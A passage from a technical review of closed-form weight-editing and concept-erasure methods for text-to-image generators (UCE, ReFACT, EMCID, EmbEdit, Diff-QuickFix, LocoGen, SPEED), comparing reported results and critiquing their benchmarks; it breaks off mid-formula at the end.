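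Other groups have since compared UCE with their own methods, so they had little reason to look for its best settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated the object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8% of images, and recognition of the other objects fell by 6.7 points. Some objects were erased much less reliably than the average suggests. Golf balls were still recognised in 56% of images, compared with 0.8% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues counted some similar objects as the same, such as tape players and cassette players, but this hardly explains the golf ball result.

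They also tried the newer generator Flux, where they edited the embedding layers instead of attention. Scores for the other objects fell by only 2.2 points, but the erased object still appeared in 23.9% of images. Churches, gas pumps and golf balls mostly still appeared after the edits meant to erase them.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity, which builds an image in steps of increasing resolution instead of using diffusion. The table gives the percentage of images in which LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, recognised the style or object. The figures after removal are calculated from the paper's scores.

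| Generator | Erased style: before | Erased style: after | Erased object: before | Erased object: after | Other objects: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 82.2 |
| Flux | 31.8 | 32.6 | 95.3 | 12.6 | 82.3 |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 38.8 | 31.4 | 95.6 | 27.5 | 69.3 |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 63.2 | 23.3 | 96.4 | 24.7 | 69.4 |

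UCE removes most objects from all four generators, so the formula is useful well beyond the U-Net models it was designed for. It harms other objects more than in the original paper, lowering their scores by 12 to 27 points. The style results are especially poor for Flux. Kumar and colleagues report 67% success there, but LLaVA had failed to recognise the style in 68% of images before any edit, so UCE seems to have had no effect.

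They also removed up to ten styles, either in one computation or one after another. UCE's combined score for removal and preservation fell sharply when it removed the styles one after another, and fell less when it removed them together. They attribute this to errors accumulating over repeated weight edits, much as errors do when MEMIT inserts facts one at a time.

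## ReFACT: rank-one edits to the text encoder of an image model

TIME and UCE change the matrices through which an image generator receives its prompt. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2024) instead edits the text encoder, which first turns the prompt into vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a 12-layer transformer with much the same design as GPT-2, so ROME's formula fits it almost unchanged. *ReFACT* uses the formula to update facts, for example to make the generator draw Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump for "The President of the United States".

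### From one president to another

ReFACT edits W_proj, the second matrix of one MLP in the text encoder. For the subject "President of the United States", the memory key is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token, "States", averaged over several prompts such as "An image of the President of the United States". Each token in this encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2, so the vector at "States" can reflect the whole phrase.

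ReFACT can't search for the memory value as ROME does, because ROME looks for a vector that makes the next word more probable, and CLIP's text encoder doesn't predict words. CLIP puts a marker at the end of every text and is trained to make the marker's final vector similar to the vector of a matching image. The marker is the only token that can draw on all the others, so its vector summarises the prompt. Arad and colleagues therefore search for a value that moves the marker's vector for "The President of the United States" towards its vector for "Joe Biden".

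Let s be the edit prompt and x₁ the target, "Joe Biden". The other texts, x₂, x₃ and so on, are "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". E(x) is the summary of a text in the original encoder, and E_z(s) is the summary of the edit prompt when a trial vector z replaces the MLP's output at "States". The search minimises

L(z) = exp(d(E_z(s), E(x₁))) / Σ_j exp(d(E_z(s), E(x_j)))

where d is the distance between two vectors. Suppose the edit prompt starts at a distance of 5 from "Joe Biden", 2 from "Donald Trump" and 6 from "A cat". The loss is then 0.27. If z swaps the first two distances, it falls to 0.01. After at most 100 steps, ROME's rank-one formula writes the key and the value into W_proj.

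In early experiments, only minimising the distance to "Joe Biden" worked less well, as did using an image as the target. When the target was a picture of a female doctor, the edited model generated doctors with similar hair, skin colour and poses.

This loss lacks a penalty like the one ROME uses to protect other facts about the subject. That may be one reason why a ReFACT edit that should only add glasses to a celebrity can change the whole face. TIME preserves faces better than ReFACT.

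ReFACT also requires the new president to be someone the model can already draw. For an unknown person, Arad and colleagues first used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of a subject to link a new word to that subject. They then used ReFACT to redirect the president's title to a prompt containing that word. Their only evidence that this works is a set of example images.

### Choosing the layer by trial

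Arad and colleagues chose a layer by trying the edit at each of the first 11 layers on a small set of validation edits, not by causal tracing. The last layer is unsuitable because no attention follows its MLP, so a change at "States" could not reach the end marker.

The choice of layer made little difference. On ten validation edits from the ReFACT dataset, efficacy was at least 99.6% at every layer. The geometric mean of generalisation and specificity ranged from 87.8% to 95.5%, with the best result at layer 7 (counting from 0). On validation edits from TIMED, the dataset built for TIME, the range was 76.1% to 81.7%, and layer 9 was best. With so few edits, much of this variation could be chance. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that ROME inserted facts well at nearly every layer they tested in GPT-J.

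Facial expressions depended more on which layer was edited. Arad and colleagues edited the text encoder so that prompts for doctors would produce people who looked happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or surprised. The emotions were more visible after edits to the lower layers than to the deeper ones.

### RoAD and the comparison with TIME

ReFACT's dataset, RoAD (Roles and Appearances Dataset), has 100 edits, 90 of them for testing. One edit moves the title "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William. Images generated from five prompts, including "The Prince of Wales in the park" and "Heir apparent to the British throne", should then show William. Images from five other prompts, including "Prince Harry" and "Prince Charles", should stay the same, since the edit changes who holds the title, not what Charles looks like. Other edits give one thing the appearance of another,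 such as making an apple look like an avocado. Only the role edits are much like the facts in CounterFact.

A CLIP model larger than the generator's own does the scoring. An image for "The Prince of Wales in the park" counts as a success if

CLIP(image, "Prince William in the park") > CLIP(image, "Prince Charles in the park")

For a neighbouring prompt such as "Prince Harry", the image has to match "Prince Harry" better than "Prince William". The table gives the results in per cent, except for FID, which measures general image quality (lower is better).

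| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMED | Unedited model | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 | 12.67 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 | 12.48 |
| RoAD | Unedited model | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 12.47 |

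ReFACT does better than TIME while changing 0.24% of the model's parameters, compared with 1.95% for TIME. (The 2.2% given earlier for TIME leaves the text encoder out of the total.) But ReFACT is much slower, because its search for the value takes up to two minutes per edit, while TIME needs no search.

The gap on RoAD is large partly because TIME is poorly suited to the dataset. TIME pairs the tokens of one prompt with the same tokens in another, and "apple" has no matching token in "avocado". For such edits, Arad and colleagues could only apply TIME to the padding tokens that fill up a short prompt. On TIMED, which is a fairer test, ReFACT's advantage is mainly in generalisation, and it leads in specificity by only about three points.

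UCE is a better cross-attention baseline than TIME for RoAD because it doesn't need matching tokens. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both UCE and ReFACT on RoAD in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. UCE reached 78.2% efficacy, 69.3% generalisation and 92.1% specificity, while ReFACT reached 92.9%, 86.4% and 96.4%. ReFACT's lead is smaller here than in the comparison with TIME.

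### What the score can't detect

The score compares only two descriptions, so it misses any change that involves neither. Before the edit to the president, a few images for the prompt "A president" showed Trump. After the edit, the same starting noise produced a generic president who was neither Trump nor Biden. A test that checks only for Biden would count this as no change.

It is also as lenient as the score for TIMED, and Xiong and colleagues criticise both for this. The result also depends on which CLIP model is used for scoring. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a specificity of 95.7% on TIMED with the large CLIP model used for ReFACT, but 88.6% with a smaller one used in later work. That work made some changes to the test prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

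A more basic limit is that a picture of Biden doesn't show whether the model has learned that he is president. The edit may only have linked a phrase to his face. With a language model, one can also ask who the president's wife is or who held the office before. RoAD has no such questions, so its high scores don't show that ReFACT avoids the failures that RippleEdits and MQuAKE revealed in ROME.

### EMCID: hundreds of edits at once

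Arad and colleagues also made 90 ReFACT edits in sequence and found only a slight drop in all three measures, although some edits wore off. One that turned carnations into foxgloves weakened after 20 edits. Xiong and colleagues found that ReFACT performed poorly beyond 30 edits on a harder test, where each edit replaces one kind of object with a similar one, such as a timber wolf with a tiger.

Their own method, EMCID, does for ReFACT roughly what MEMIT did for ROME. It inserts all the edits together and spreads them over several MLPs of the text encoder. With K, R and C₀ as in MEMIT, the weight change is

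Δ = α R Kᵀ (α K Kᵀ + (1 − α) C₀)⁻¹

Setting α to 0.5 gives MEMIT's formula exactly, and a larger α favours the new concepts over the preserved ones.

The search for each memory value has two goals. The first is to bring the summary of the source prompt close to that of the destination prompt, much as in ReFACT. The second is to make the denoiser's predictions for the source prompt match those for the destination prompt, using pictures generated from the destination prompt with noise added. A user can therefore supply pictures instead of a destination prompt, which helps when a concept is hard to describe.

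When there was a destination prompt, adding the denoiser to the text goal made little difference. In a test with 100 edits, a classifier's confidence that images showed the new object rose by 0.513 with the text goal alone and by 0.533 with both. The damage to other objects was almost the same.

Xiong and colleagues also chose their layers by trial. They tested every range of neighbouring layers and got the best balance by editing every layer except the last. Editing fewer layers preserved other concepts better but weakened the edits. For artists' styles, which are easier to erase, they edited only layers 7 to 10.

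Stable Diffusion draws the wrong thing for "snowbird" but can draw the same bird as a "junco". In one practical test, EMCID redirected 140 such names in a single computation.

| Method | Gain in confidence, simple prompts | Gain in confidence, varied prompts | Change for other objects | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 13.93 |
| UCE | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.75 | 138.42 |
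| EMCID | 0.57 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 15.00 |

UCE ruined the model, while EMCID corrected many of the names with a modest loss on other objects. EMCID also erased 1,000 artists' styles with hardly any loss on everyday captions, whereas UCE had failed by 500. Xiong and colleagues report at most 1,000 simultaneous edits, and only for styles; for arbitrary objects, they tested up to 300. Kim and Qi nevertheless credit EMCID with more than 1,000.

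EMCID could not erase nudity, because many prompts that don't contain the word still produce nude images. UCE, which edits cross-attention, partly erased it. Very famous pictures were also hard to remove. After an edit to "Vincent van Gogh", the model could still reproduce *The Starry Night* until a second edit targeted the title.

### EmbEdit: changing the word instead of a layer

Before its first layer, a text encoder looks up a fixed vector for each token, called an embedding. EmbEdit, introduced in *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), changes only this vector and leaves the layers unchanged. An earlier version appeared as *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024).

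To make bears white, EmbEdit adjusts the embedding of "bear" to bring the encoder's output for "bear" closer to its output for "polar bear". It uses gradient descent, with no closed-form step, and stops when the squared distance between the two outputs has fallen to 20% or 30% of its starting value. For a one-token word, this changes 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2,048 in Stable Diffusion XL and 4,864 in Flux, because the last two models have two text encoders each. An edit took 0.37 seconds, compared with about 90 for ReFACT.

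The table gives the results in per cent. "Separate" means that each edit starts from a fresh model.

| Generator and test | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TIMED, separate | TIME | 87.2 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| | EmbEdit | 93.2 | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TIMED, in sequence | ReFACT | 76.4 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| | EmbEdit | 96.6 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
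| Stable Diffusion 1.4, RoAD, in sequence | ReFACT | 92.3 | 83.5 | 80.4 |
| | EmbEdit | 91.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, TIMED, separate | TIME | 81.0 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| | EmbEdit | 92.9 | 77.9 | 87.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, TIMED, in sequence | ReFACT | 51.4 | 35.9 | 90.6 |
| | EmbEdit | 90.6 | 89.2 | 76.9 |
| Flux, TIMED, separate | EmbEdit | 98.1 | 68.4 | 73.4 |

EmbEdit clearly beats TIME, which made both Stable Diffusion models produce noise when the edits were applied in sequence. Its advantage over ReFACT is less consistent. According to He and colleagues, EmbEdit wins on all three measures on RoAD, but in their own figures ReFACT is about a point ahead on two of them. ReFACT is also more specific on TIMED, although on Stable Diffusion XL this is partly because half of its edits didn't take effect. The table has no results for ReFACT on separate edits, where it had done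 best, or for any of EmbEdit's rivals on Flux.

Some choices in the tests also favour EmbEdit. He et al. removed "puppy" from the prompts that an edit to "dog" should change, arguing that the two words have different meanings. EmbEdit must fail on such prompts, because a prompt without the edited token produces the same vectors as before. With ReFACT, by contrast, an edit to "A cat" also affected "Kitten". He et al. also list 27 edits as unsuitable, including green dogs and blue bananas.

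The same property protects every prompt that doesn't contain an edited token. Separate edits should therefore lose specificity mainly on prompts that do contain one. For instance, after an edit to make ice cream strawberry-flavoured, "a bucket of ice" came out red.

He and colleagues also balanced gender in images of people in six professions better than TIME or UCE, with an average deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.31 and 0.39. But they adjusted these edits by hand, and an automatic version had a deviation of 0.44, worse than either.

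### Was it necessary to find a layer?

Changing a default such as the colour of a bear evidently doesn't depend on finding a particular layer to edit. ReFACT works at almost any layer it can use, EMCID works best when it edits nearly all of them, and EmbEdit works without editing any.

He and colleagues go further and argue that the word embeddings contain these defaults. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of typically red and typically yellow objects, and it identified the colour of new objects with 90% accuracy. This shows that the embeddings contain information about colour, but not that the generator relies on it to draw a bear. As with TIME, the success of the edits can't show this either, because making "bear" act like "polar bear" is close to rewriting the prompt.

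The location of an edit affects which phrases it can distinguish. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so editing the embeddings of the tokens in "The President of the United States" could also affect "the president of Mexico". An MLP in a later layer receives a vector that already combines the words of the phrase. In example images from Xiong and colleagues, an EMCID edit that made Biden the US president carried over to "The American President" and left the presidents of Mexico largely unchanged. This is a good reason to edit a fact about a phrase after the encoder has combined its words, even if the choice among later layers hardly matters.

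## Where image models hold visual knowledge: Diff-QuickFix, LocoGen and later architectures

TIME, UCE, ReFACT and EMCID choose where to edit without causal tracing. Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, then built Diff-QuickFix to edit the layer that the traces identified.

### Tracing a picture

In the corrupted run for the prompt "Airplane in the style of Van Gogh", Basu and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer matches the prompt. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but copy in one layer's activations from the clean, noise-free run. If the style comes back, they call that layer causal for style.

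They traced both the denoiser and the text encoder. By their count, the denoiser has 70 layers, including cross-attention, self-attention (in which parts of the picture exchange information) and convolutional layers. They restored a whole denoiser layer at every denoising step. In the text encoder, they restored one self-attention layer or MLP at a time, at a single token.

A language model gives the right answer a probability, but an image has no such number, so they used the CLIP score:

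indirect effect = CLIP(restored image, prompt) − CLIP(corrupted image, prompt)

The second term is the same for every layer, so the first is enough to rank them.

Good and bad restorations had similar CLIP scores, so it was hard to decide which layers counted as causal. For ten prompts per attribute, people judged whether each restored image matched its prompt. Basu and colleagues then set the threshold at the lowest average CLIP score among the layers that passed on all ten prompts. The threshold turns a graded effect into a yes or no, so the number of causal layers depends partly on where it falls.

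### Many sites in the denoiser, one in the text encoder

Causal layers were scattered across the denoiser and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style, but not for objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle was causal only for actions.

Cross-attention otherwise had little effect in tracing, which restores one cross-attention layer while the others still receive the noisy prompt. Layers with little effect alone can still matter as a group, so this result is compatible with the success of UCE and of TIME, which changes all the cross-attention layers together.

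It is also unclear whether the causal layers store any knowledge. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt, copying activations from a clean run into some of these layers still restored the right image. A layer's activations already represent the unfinished picture, so copying them may just copy part of the clean picture.

In the text encoder, the only causal state for all the attributes was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. ROME's traces had pointed to the same token, but to MLPs in the middle layers.

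The procedure may explain part of this difference. Meng and colleagues saw the MLP peak only when they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time, so they could have missed a group of MLPs that matter together. The first attention layer's clean output at the last subject token can draw on the original embeddings of all the subject's words, so restoring it comes close to removing the noise, which would explain why it can repair the damage.

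### Diff-QuickFix

Diff-QuickFix edits W_out, the last matrix in that first self-attention layer. W_out converts the information gathered from the tokens into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

To remove Van Gogh's style, the user pairs the caption "Van Gogh" with "Painting". The memory key k is the vector that enters W_out at the last subject token of "Van Gogh". The memory value v is the output that the original W_out gives for "Painting". With W as the original matrix and one or more such pairs, the same least-squares problem as in TIME, with penalty weight λ, gives

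**W' = (λW + Σ_i v_ik_iᵀ)(λI + Σ_i k_ik_iᵀ)⁻¹**

As in TIME, the value comes from another prompt, so the method needs no search.

A Diff-QuickFix edit takes about a second, compared with 6 to 6.5 minutes for two fine-tuning methods. The paper's stated speed-up is 1,000-fold, but these times work out to less than 400-fold. Judged by CLIP score, Diff-QuickFix removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning did, and it removed ten concepts at once about as well as one.

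It also updated facts, such as who is president of the United States. The average CLIP score, again multiplied by 100, fell from 28 to 23 for the outdated answer and rose from 22 to 29 for the correct one. These averages don't show how often the model drew the right person.

### Why ReFACT can edit layers that tracing missed

When Basu and colleagues applied the same formula to the other 11 self-attention layers, the edits failed. Tracing therefore predicted which self-attention layer to edit, a much better result than Hase and colleagues had found for ROME in GPT-J.

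However, ReFACT edits an MLP in the same kind of encoder, and the edit works at almost any layer. Basu and colleagues didn't try editing MLPs, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who relied on the trace would have ruled out edits that work very well.

This is probably because the two methods choose the memory value differently. At a later layer, Diff-QuickFix makes the layer add what it would normally add for "Painting", but the running total already contains what earlier layers added for "Van Gogh". ReFACT searches for a value that moves the encoder's final summary of the prompt towards the target, which can outweigh the contributions of other layers.

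If so, tracing can help find a layer where an ordinary value is enough, but it can't rule out layers where an optimised value would work. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the methods also edit different kinds of layer. Putting an optimised value into one of the self-attention layers where Diff-QuickFix failed would be a better test.

### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

The single causal state appears in only some image generators. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. Stable Diffusion XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, while DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model's encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's denoiser were causal, and DeepFloyd's denoiser had no strong causal layers.

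LocoGen locates visual knowledge without adding noise. Suppose the prompt is "A house in the style of Van Gogh". Most cross-attention layers receive this prompt, but a few neighbouring ones receive "a painting" instead. If the Van Gogh style disappears from the image, those layers control it.

LocoGen tests how the picture changes when layers receive different text, which is a direct effect, whereas tracing tests how well a layer's clean state can repair a damaged run, which is an indirect effect. A layer could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

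LocoGen tries every block of m neighbouring layers, starting with small values of m. With 16 layers and m = 2, it tests 15 blocks. For styles and objects, it picks the block that makes the images match the original prompt least. For facts, it picks the block that makes the images best match the new answer, such as "Joe Biden".

The selected blocks contained two to five layers. The table shows the layer at which each block starts.

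| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 or 16 | 3 | 6 or 12 |

In DeepFloyd, the block that controlled a fact varied by prompt. Intervening on the block at layer 6 changed the British monarch shown in the image, while the US president changed with an intervention on the block at layer 12. This is weaker evidence that one part of the model handles facts, since a search over many blocks will often find one that works for a particular prompt.

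Five people compared 132 pairs of images from the other four models, made with and without the swap. They rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The headline figure of 92.6% counts every rating above 1, including ratings of 2, which are only one step above no change. The share of ratings that were at least 4 was 86.7% for facts, 62.2% for objects and only 37.5% for styles. The selected layers therefore control much of what determines which person is shown, but often only part of a style.

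### Editing the layers that LocoGen finds

LocoEdit edits W_k and W_v in closed form, and only in the selected layers. It solves the same kind of least-squares problem as TIME, with the text vector of the last subject token as the memory key.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did about as well as Diff-QuickFix on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. It also worked in the other Stable Diffusion models and OpenJourney, though style edits had less effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL.

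Basu and colleagues report that editing the selected layers works better than editing all of them, but their only evidence is example images. TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer and often succeed, so selecting layers may improve edits but isn't required for them to work.

In DeepFloyd, the edited model produced meaningless images even though swapping the prompt in the same layers had worked. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because T5 lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The tokens after "Van Gogh" can then also carry information about the style, but LocoEdit changes the output for only one token. The swap avoids this problem because it replaces the vectors of the whole prompt. Remapping every token might work, but could destroy too much other information.

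This can't be a general obstacle to editing at the last subject token, because such edits worked well in LLaDA, the diffusion language model, which also lets tokens draw on later ones. But those edits used an optimised value, which may have compensated for information in the other tokens.

### Details that the prompt leaves open

Swapping prompts shows where the model uses the prompt's words, but not where it determines details that the prompt leaves open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied such details in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label each person's gender, age and race. They then trained probes to predict these labels from each layer's activations.

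The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of the network. TIME changes such defaults through cross-attention, so it evidently doesn't need to edit the layers where the default is easiest to detect.

A probe can detect a detail in a layer that did nothing to determine it, so Zaleska and colleagues also intervened. They added a fixed vector to the activations of two to four self-attention layers while the model ran. This reduced the distance from an even gender balance from 0.564 to 0.087, which shows that the layers can influence the outcome. The result was close to the best rival method's 0.046.

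Fine-tuning only the selected layers reduced the distance to 0.535, while an existing fine-tuning method reduced it to 0.050. The two methods also trained the model in different ways, so the choice of layers may not explain the difference. Still, layers that work well for steering a model aren't necessarily the right ones for changing its weights.

### When text and image share attention

In the U-Net models, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors from the encoder, so an editing method can compute the vector for "roses" once and use it as the memory key in every layer.

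Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use joint attention, in which text and image tokens exchange information and every layer updates both. After the first layer, the vector for "roses" depends on the unfinished image as well as the prompt, so it changes between images and between denoising steps. A single projection therefore has no fixed text vector to remap.

Closed-form edits are still possible. One can edit the layers that process the text before it reaches the joint layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with Flux's embedding layers. One could also average the key over many images and steps, as ROME averages it over random prefixes, but the edit would then have to work for a range of keys instead of one.

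LocoGen's swap has the same difficulty, because a later layer normally receives text vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues solved this in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) by first running the model on the second prompt and saving the attention keys and values of its text tokens at every layer. They then ran the original prompt and substituted the saved vectors one layer at a time.

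"Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models" identifies the attention layers that control lettering in a picture, such as the word on a sign: one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and three of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL. These layers hold less than 1% of each model's parameters.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the swap was better at removing the old word than at writing the new one. The table shows how well the characters in the image matched each word, on a scale from 0 to 1.

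| Model | Old word: before | Old word: after | New word: before | New word: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The scores for the new word don't start at zero because different words share letters.

Lettering is also a special case. The prompt contains the word to be written, so the model only has to copy it, whereas drawing the British monarch requires knowledge of who that is. A layer that controls lettering may therefore reveal little about where the model stores facts.

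### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied where three transformer-based image generators hold knowledge of styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. Flux uses joint attention, while the other two, PixArt-α and SANA, use cross-attention to bring in the prompt.

They didn't test every block of layers as LocoGen does. Instead, they measured how much the relevant words add to the picture at each layer. Attention runs in several parallel units, called heads. For one text token and one location in the image, the contribution is

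‖Σ_h a_h O_h v_h‖

where a_h is the attention that the location pays to the token in head h, v_h is the token's attention value, and O_h is the head's output matrix. They averaged this over locations, prompts and random starting points, then selected the layers with the highest scores.

To check the selection, they gave those layers a neutral prompt in which, for example, "a character" replaced "the Batman". For Flux, they ran both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the selected layers.

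Knowledge was concentrated in a few layers in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In Flux, the swap suppressed celebrities, places and copyrighted characters much more than animals. The number of layers involved also varied between artists. In PixArt-α, changing four of the 28 layers was enough to suppress the styles of about 80% of artists, but suppressing Picasso's style took six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Using the same set of layers for every artist would therefore change too few layers for some and more than necessary for others.

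The contribution score is faster than testing the layers directly, but slightly less accurate. With six layers of PixArt-α, the layers selected by the score lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.070, compared with 0.081 for the best block found by testing every block. Direct testing took about 28 times as long.

Zarei and colleagues then erased artists' styles by fine-tuning five of PixArt-α's layers rather than making a closed-form edit. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all 28, preserved other styles better, and used about 30% less memory. The comparison doesn't show that these were the right five layers, since fine-tuning any five would also change less of the model.

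### Generators that work from coarse to fine

Visual autoregressive models, such as Infinity, first predict a coarse version of the image, then add detail at increasing resolutions. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar contribution score to find where concepts enter these models. They scored each combination of layer, scale (the current resolution) and position in the image.

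Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signals their method targets occur in the first two of ten scales, before the image has any detailed layout. The scale at which the model uses a word therefore seems to matter as much as the layer that uses it.

They tested this by training small additions to Infinity's weights to stop it from drawing nudity. In some versions, they limited the training to the selected layers, scales or positions. They then generated images from 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate content and counted how often a detector found nudity.

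| Training limited to | Nudity detections | FID on everyday captions | Training time, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no training | 211 | 29.3 | – |
| No limit | 82 | 30.1 | 35 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.2 | 10 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.2 | 12 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.9 | 8 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.9 | 6 |

Selecting layers alone did worse than unrestricted training at both removing nudity and preserving image quality. Only the full combination did better on both, though its advantage in removing nudity was small. The clearest gain is in training time.

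Swapping in a neutral prompt at the selected places, without changing any weights, reduced detections further, to 55, but raised FID to 52.4. Changing only 5% of the places can therefore damage ordinary images.

A weight edit can't be confined to one scale or position, as a swap can, because the model uses the same matrices throughout the image. Training only on certain places changes what the model learns from, but the new weights still apply everywhere. For a closed-form edit to affect only the intended places, their memory keys would still have to differ enough from those of the rest.

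## Side effects of closed-form edits in image models

A weight edit affects every prompt whose text vector overlaps with the edited one. Gandikota and colleagues found that UCE ruins Stable Diffusion once it has erased somewhere between 100 and 500 artists. Much smaller edits also do damage, but the usual tests can miss it because they check only a few other concepts and some everyday captions.

### Red cars and red buses

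*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark that measures damage closer to the erased concept. It covers 79 kinds of object from MS-COCO. Prompts can describe an object by size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or can be omitted, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

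Saha and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. UCE and its iterative extension RECE are closed-form, while SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn need training. Saha and colleagues also count the sixth method, MACE, as closed-form, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, class it as a training method.

The table gives the results in per cent, as judged by CLIP. Three models that answer questions about images gave similar figures.

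| Method | Concepts to preserve: drawn correctly | Attribute drawn on the wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9 | 60.0 |

On SEE, UCE lowers accuracy on the concepts it should preserve by 25 points. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test, recognition of other objects rose slightly. The choice of objects probably explains part of the difference, since their test used objects with little in common, such as golf balls and churches, whereas SEE includes many concepts closely related to each erased one.

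The closer a concept is to the erased one, the more likely the edit is to damage it. Erasing "red car" also alters "red bus", and after "blue couch" was erased with each of six methods, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair. UCE's formula makes this likely, since the text vectors of similar concepts overlap more. A user could add "red bus" to UCE's list of concepts to preserve, but would have to think of every similar concept in advance. The training methods did worse than UCE, so the problem isn't specific to closed-form edits.

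Saha and colleagues also found that erased concepts can often still appear in the images.

The last column of the table reports attribute leakage. Each test prompt, such as "a wooden bench and a bird", names an attribute, the erased object and another object. After the methods erased "bench", the model drew a wooden bird. Like CounterFact+ for language models, the test puts the edited concept and an unrelated one in the same prompt.

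The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of cases, so the edits account for only 17 to 26 percentage points of the leakage. In the attention maps, the attention for "wooden" moves from the bench to the bird. This is probably because the edit removes the object but leaves the adjective in the prompt, so the model applies the adjective to whatever object remains.

### Other people and things

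*Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that editing one fact can also change how a model depicts other named people or things, and that frequent updates make this worse. ReFACT's high specificity on RoAD doesn't rule this out, because RoAD checks only five neighbouring prompts per edit and can miss changes to other names.

Liu and Wang's remedy has two parts. The first, Entity-Aware Text Alignment, penalises changes to entities that an edit should leave alone, whereas ROME's penalty protects other facts about the edited subject. The second then projects the update onto a null space to limit its effect on existing knowledge.

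### Null-space edits need room

SPEED, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, brings AlphaEdit's null-space projector P to cross-attention. The preserved keys are now the text vectors of the concepts to preserve, and the edited matrices are W_k and W_v. With K for the text vectors of the erased concepts and R for the gaps between their target and current outputs, the basic version minimises

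‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The solution is AlphaEdit's formula with μ = 1, and the weight change is ΔP. As in AlphaEdit, the preserved outputs do not change if P is exact. UCE does not guarantee this.

However, an exact null space gets smaller as the list of preserved concepts grows:

free directions = entries in a text vector − rank of C₀

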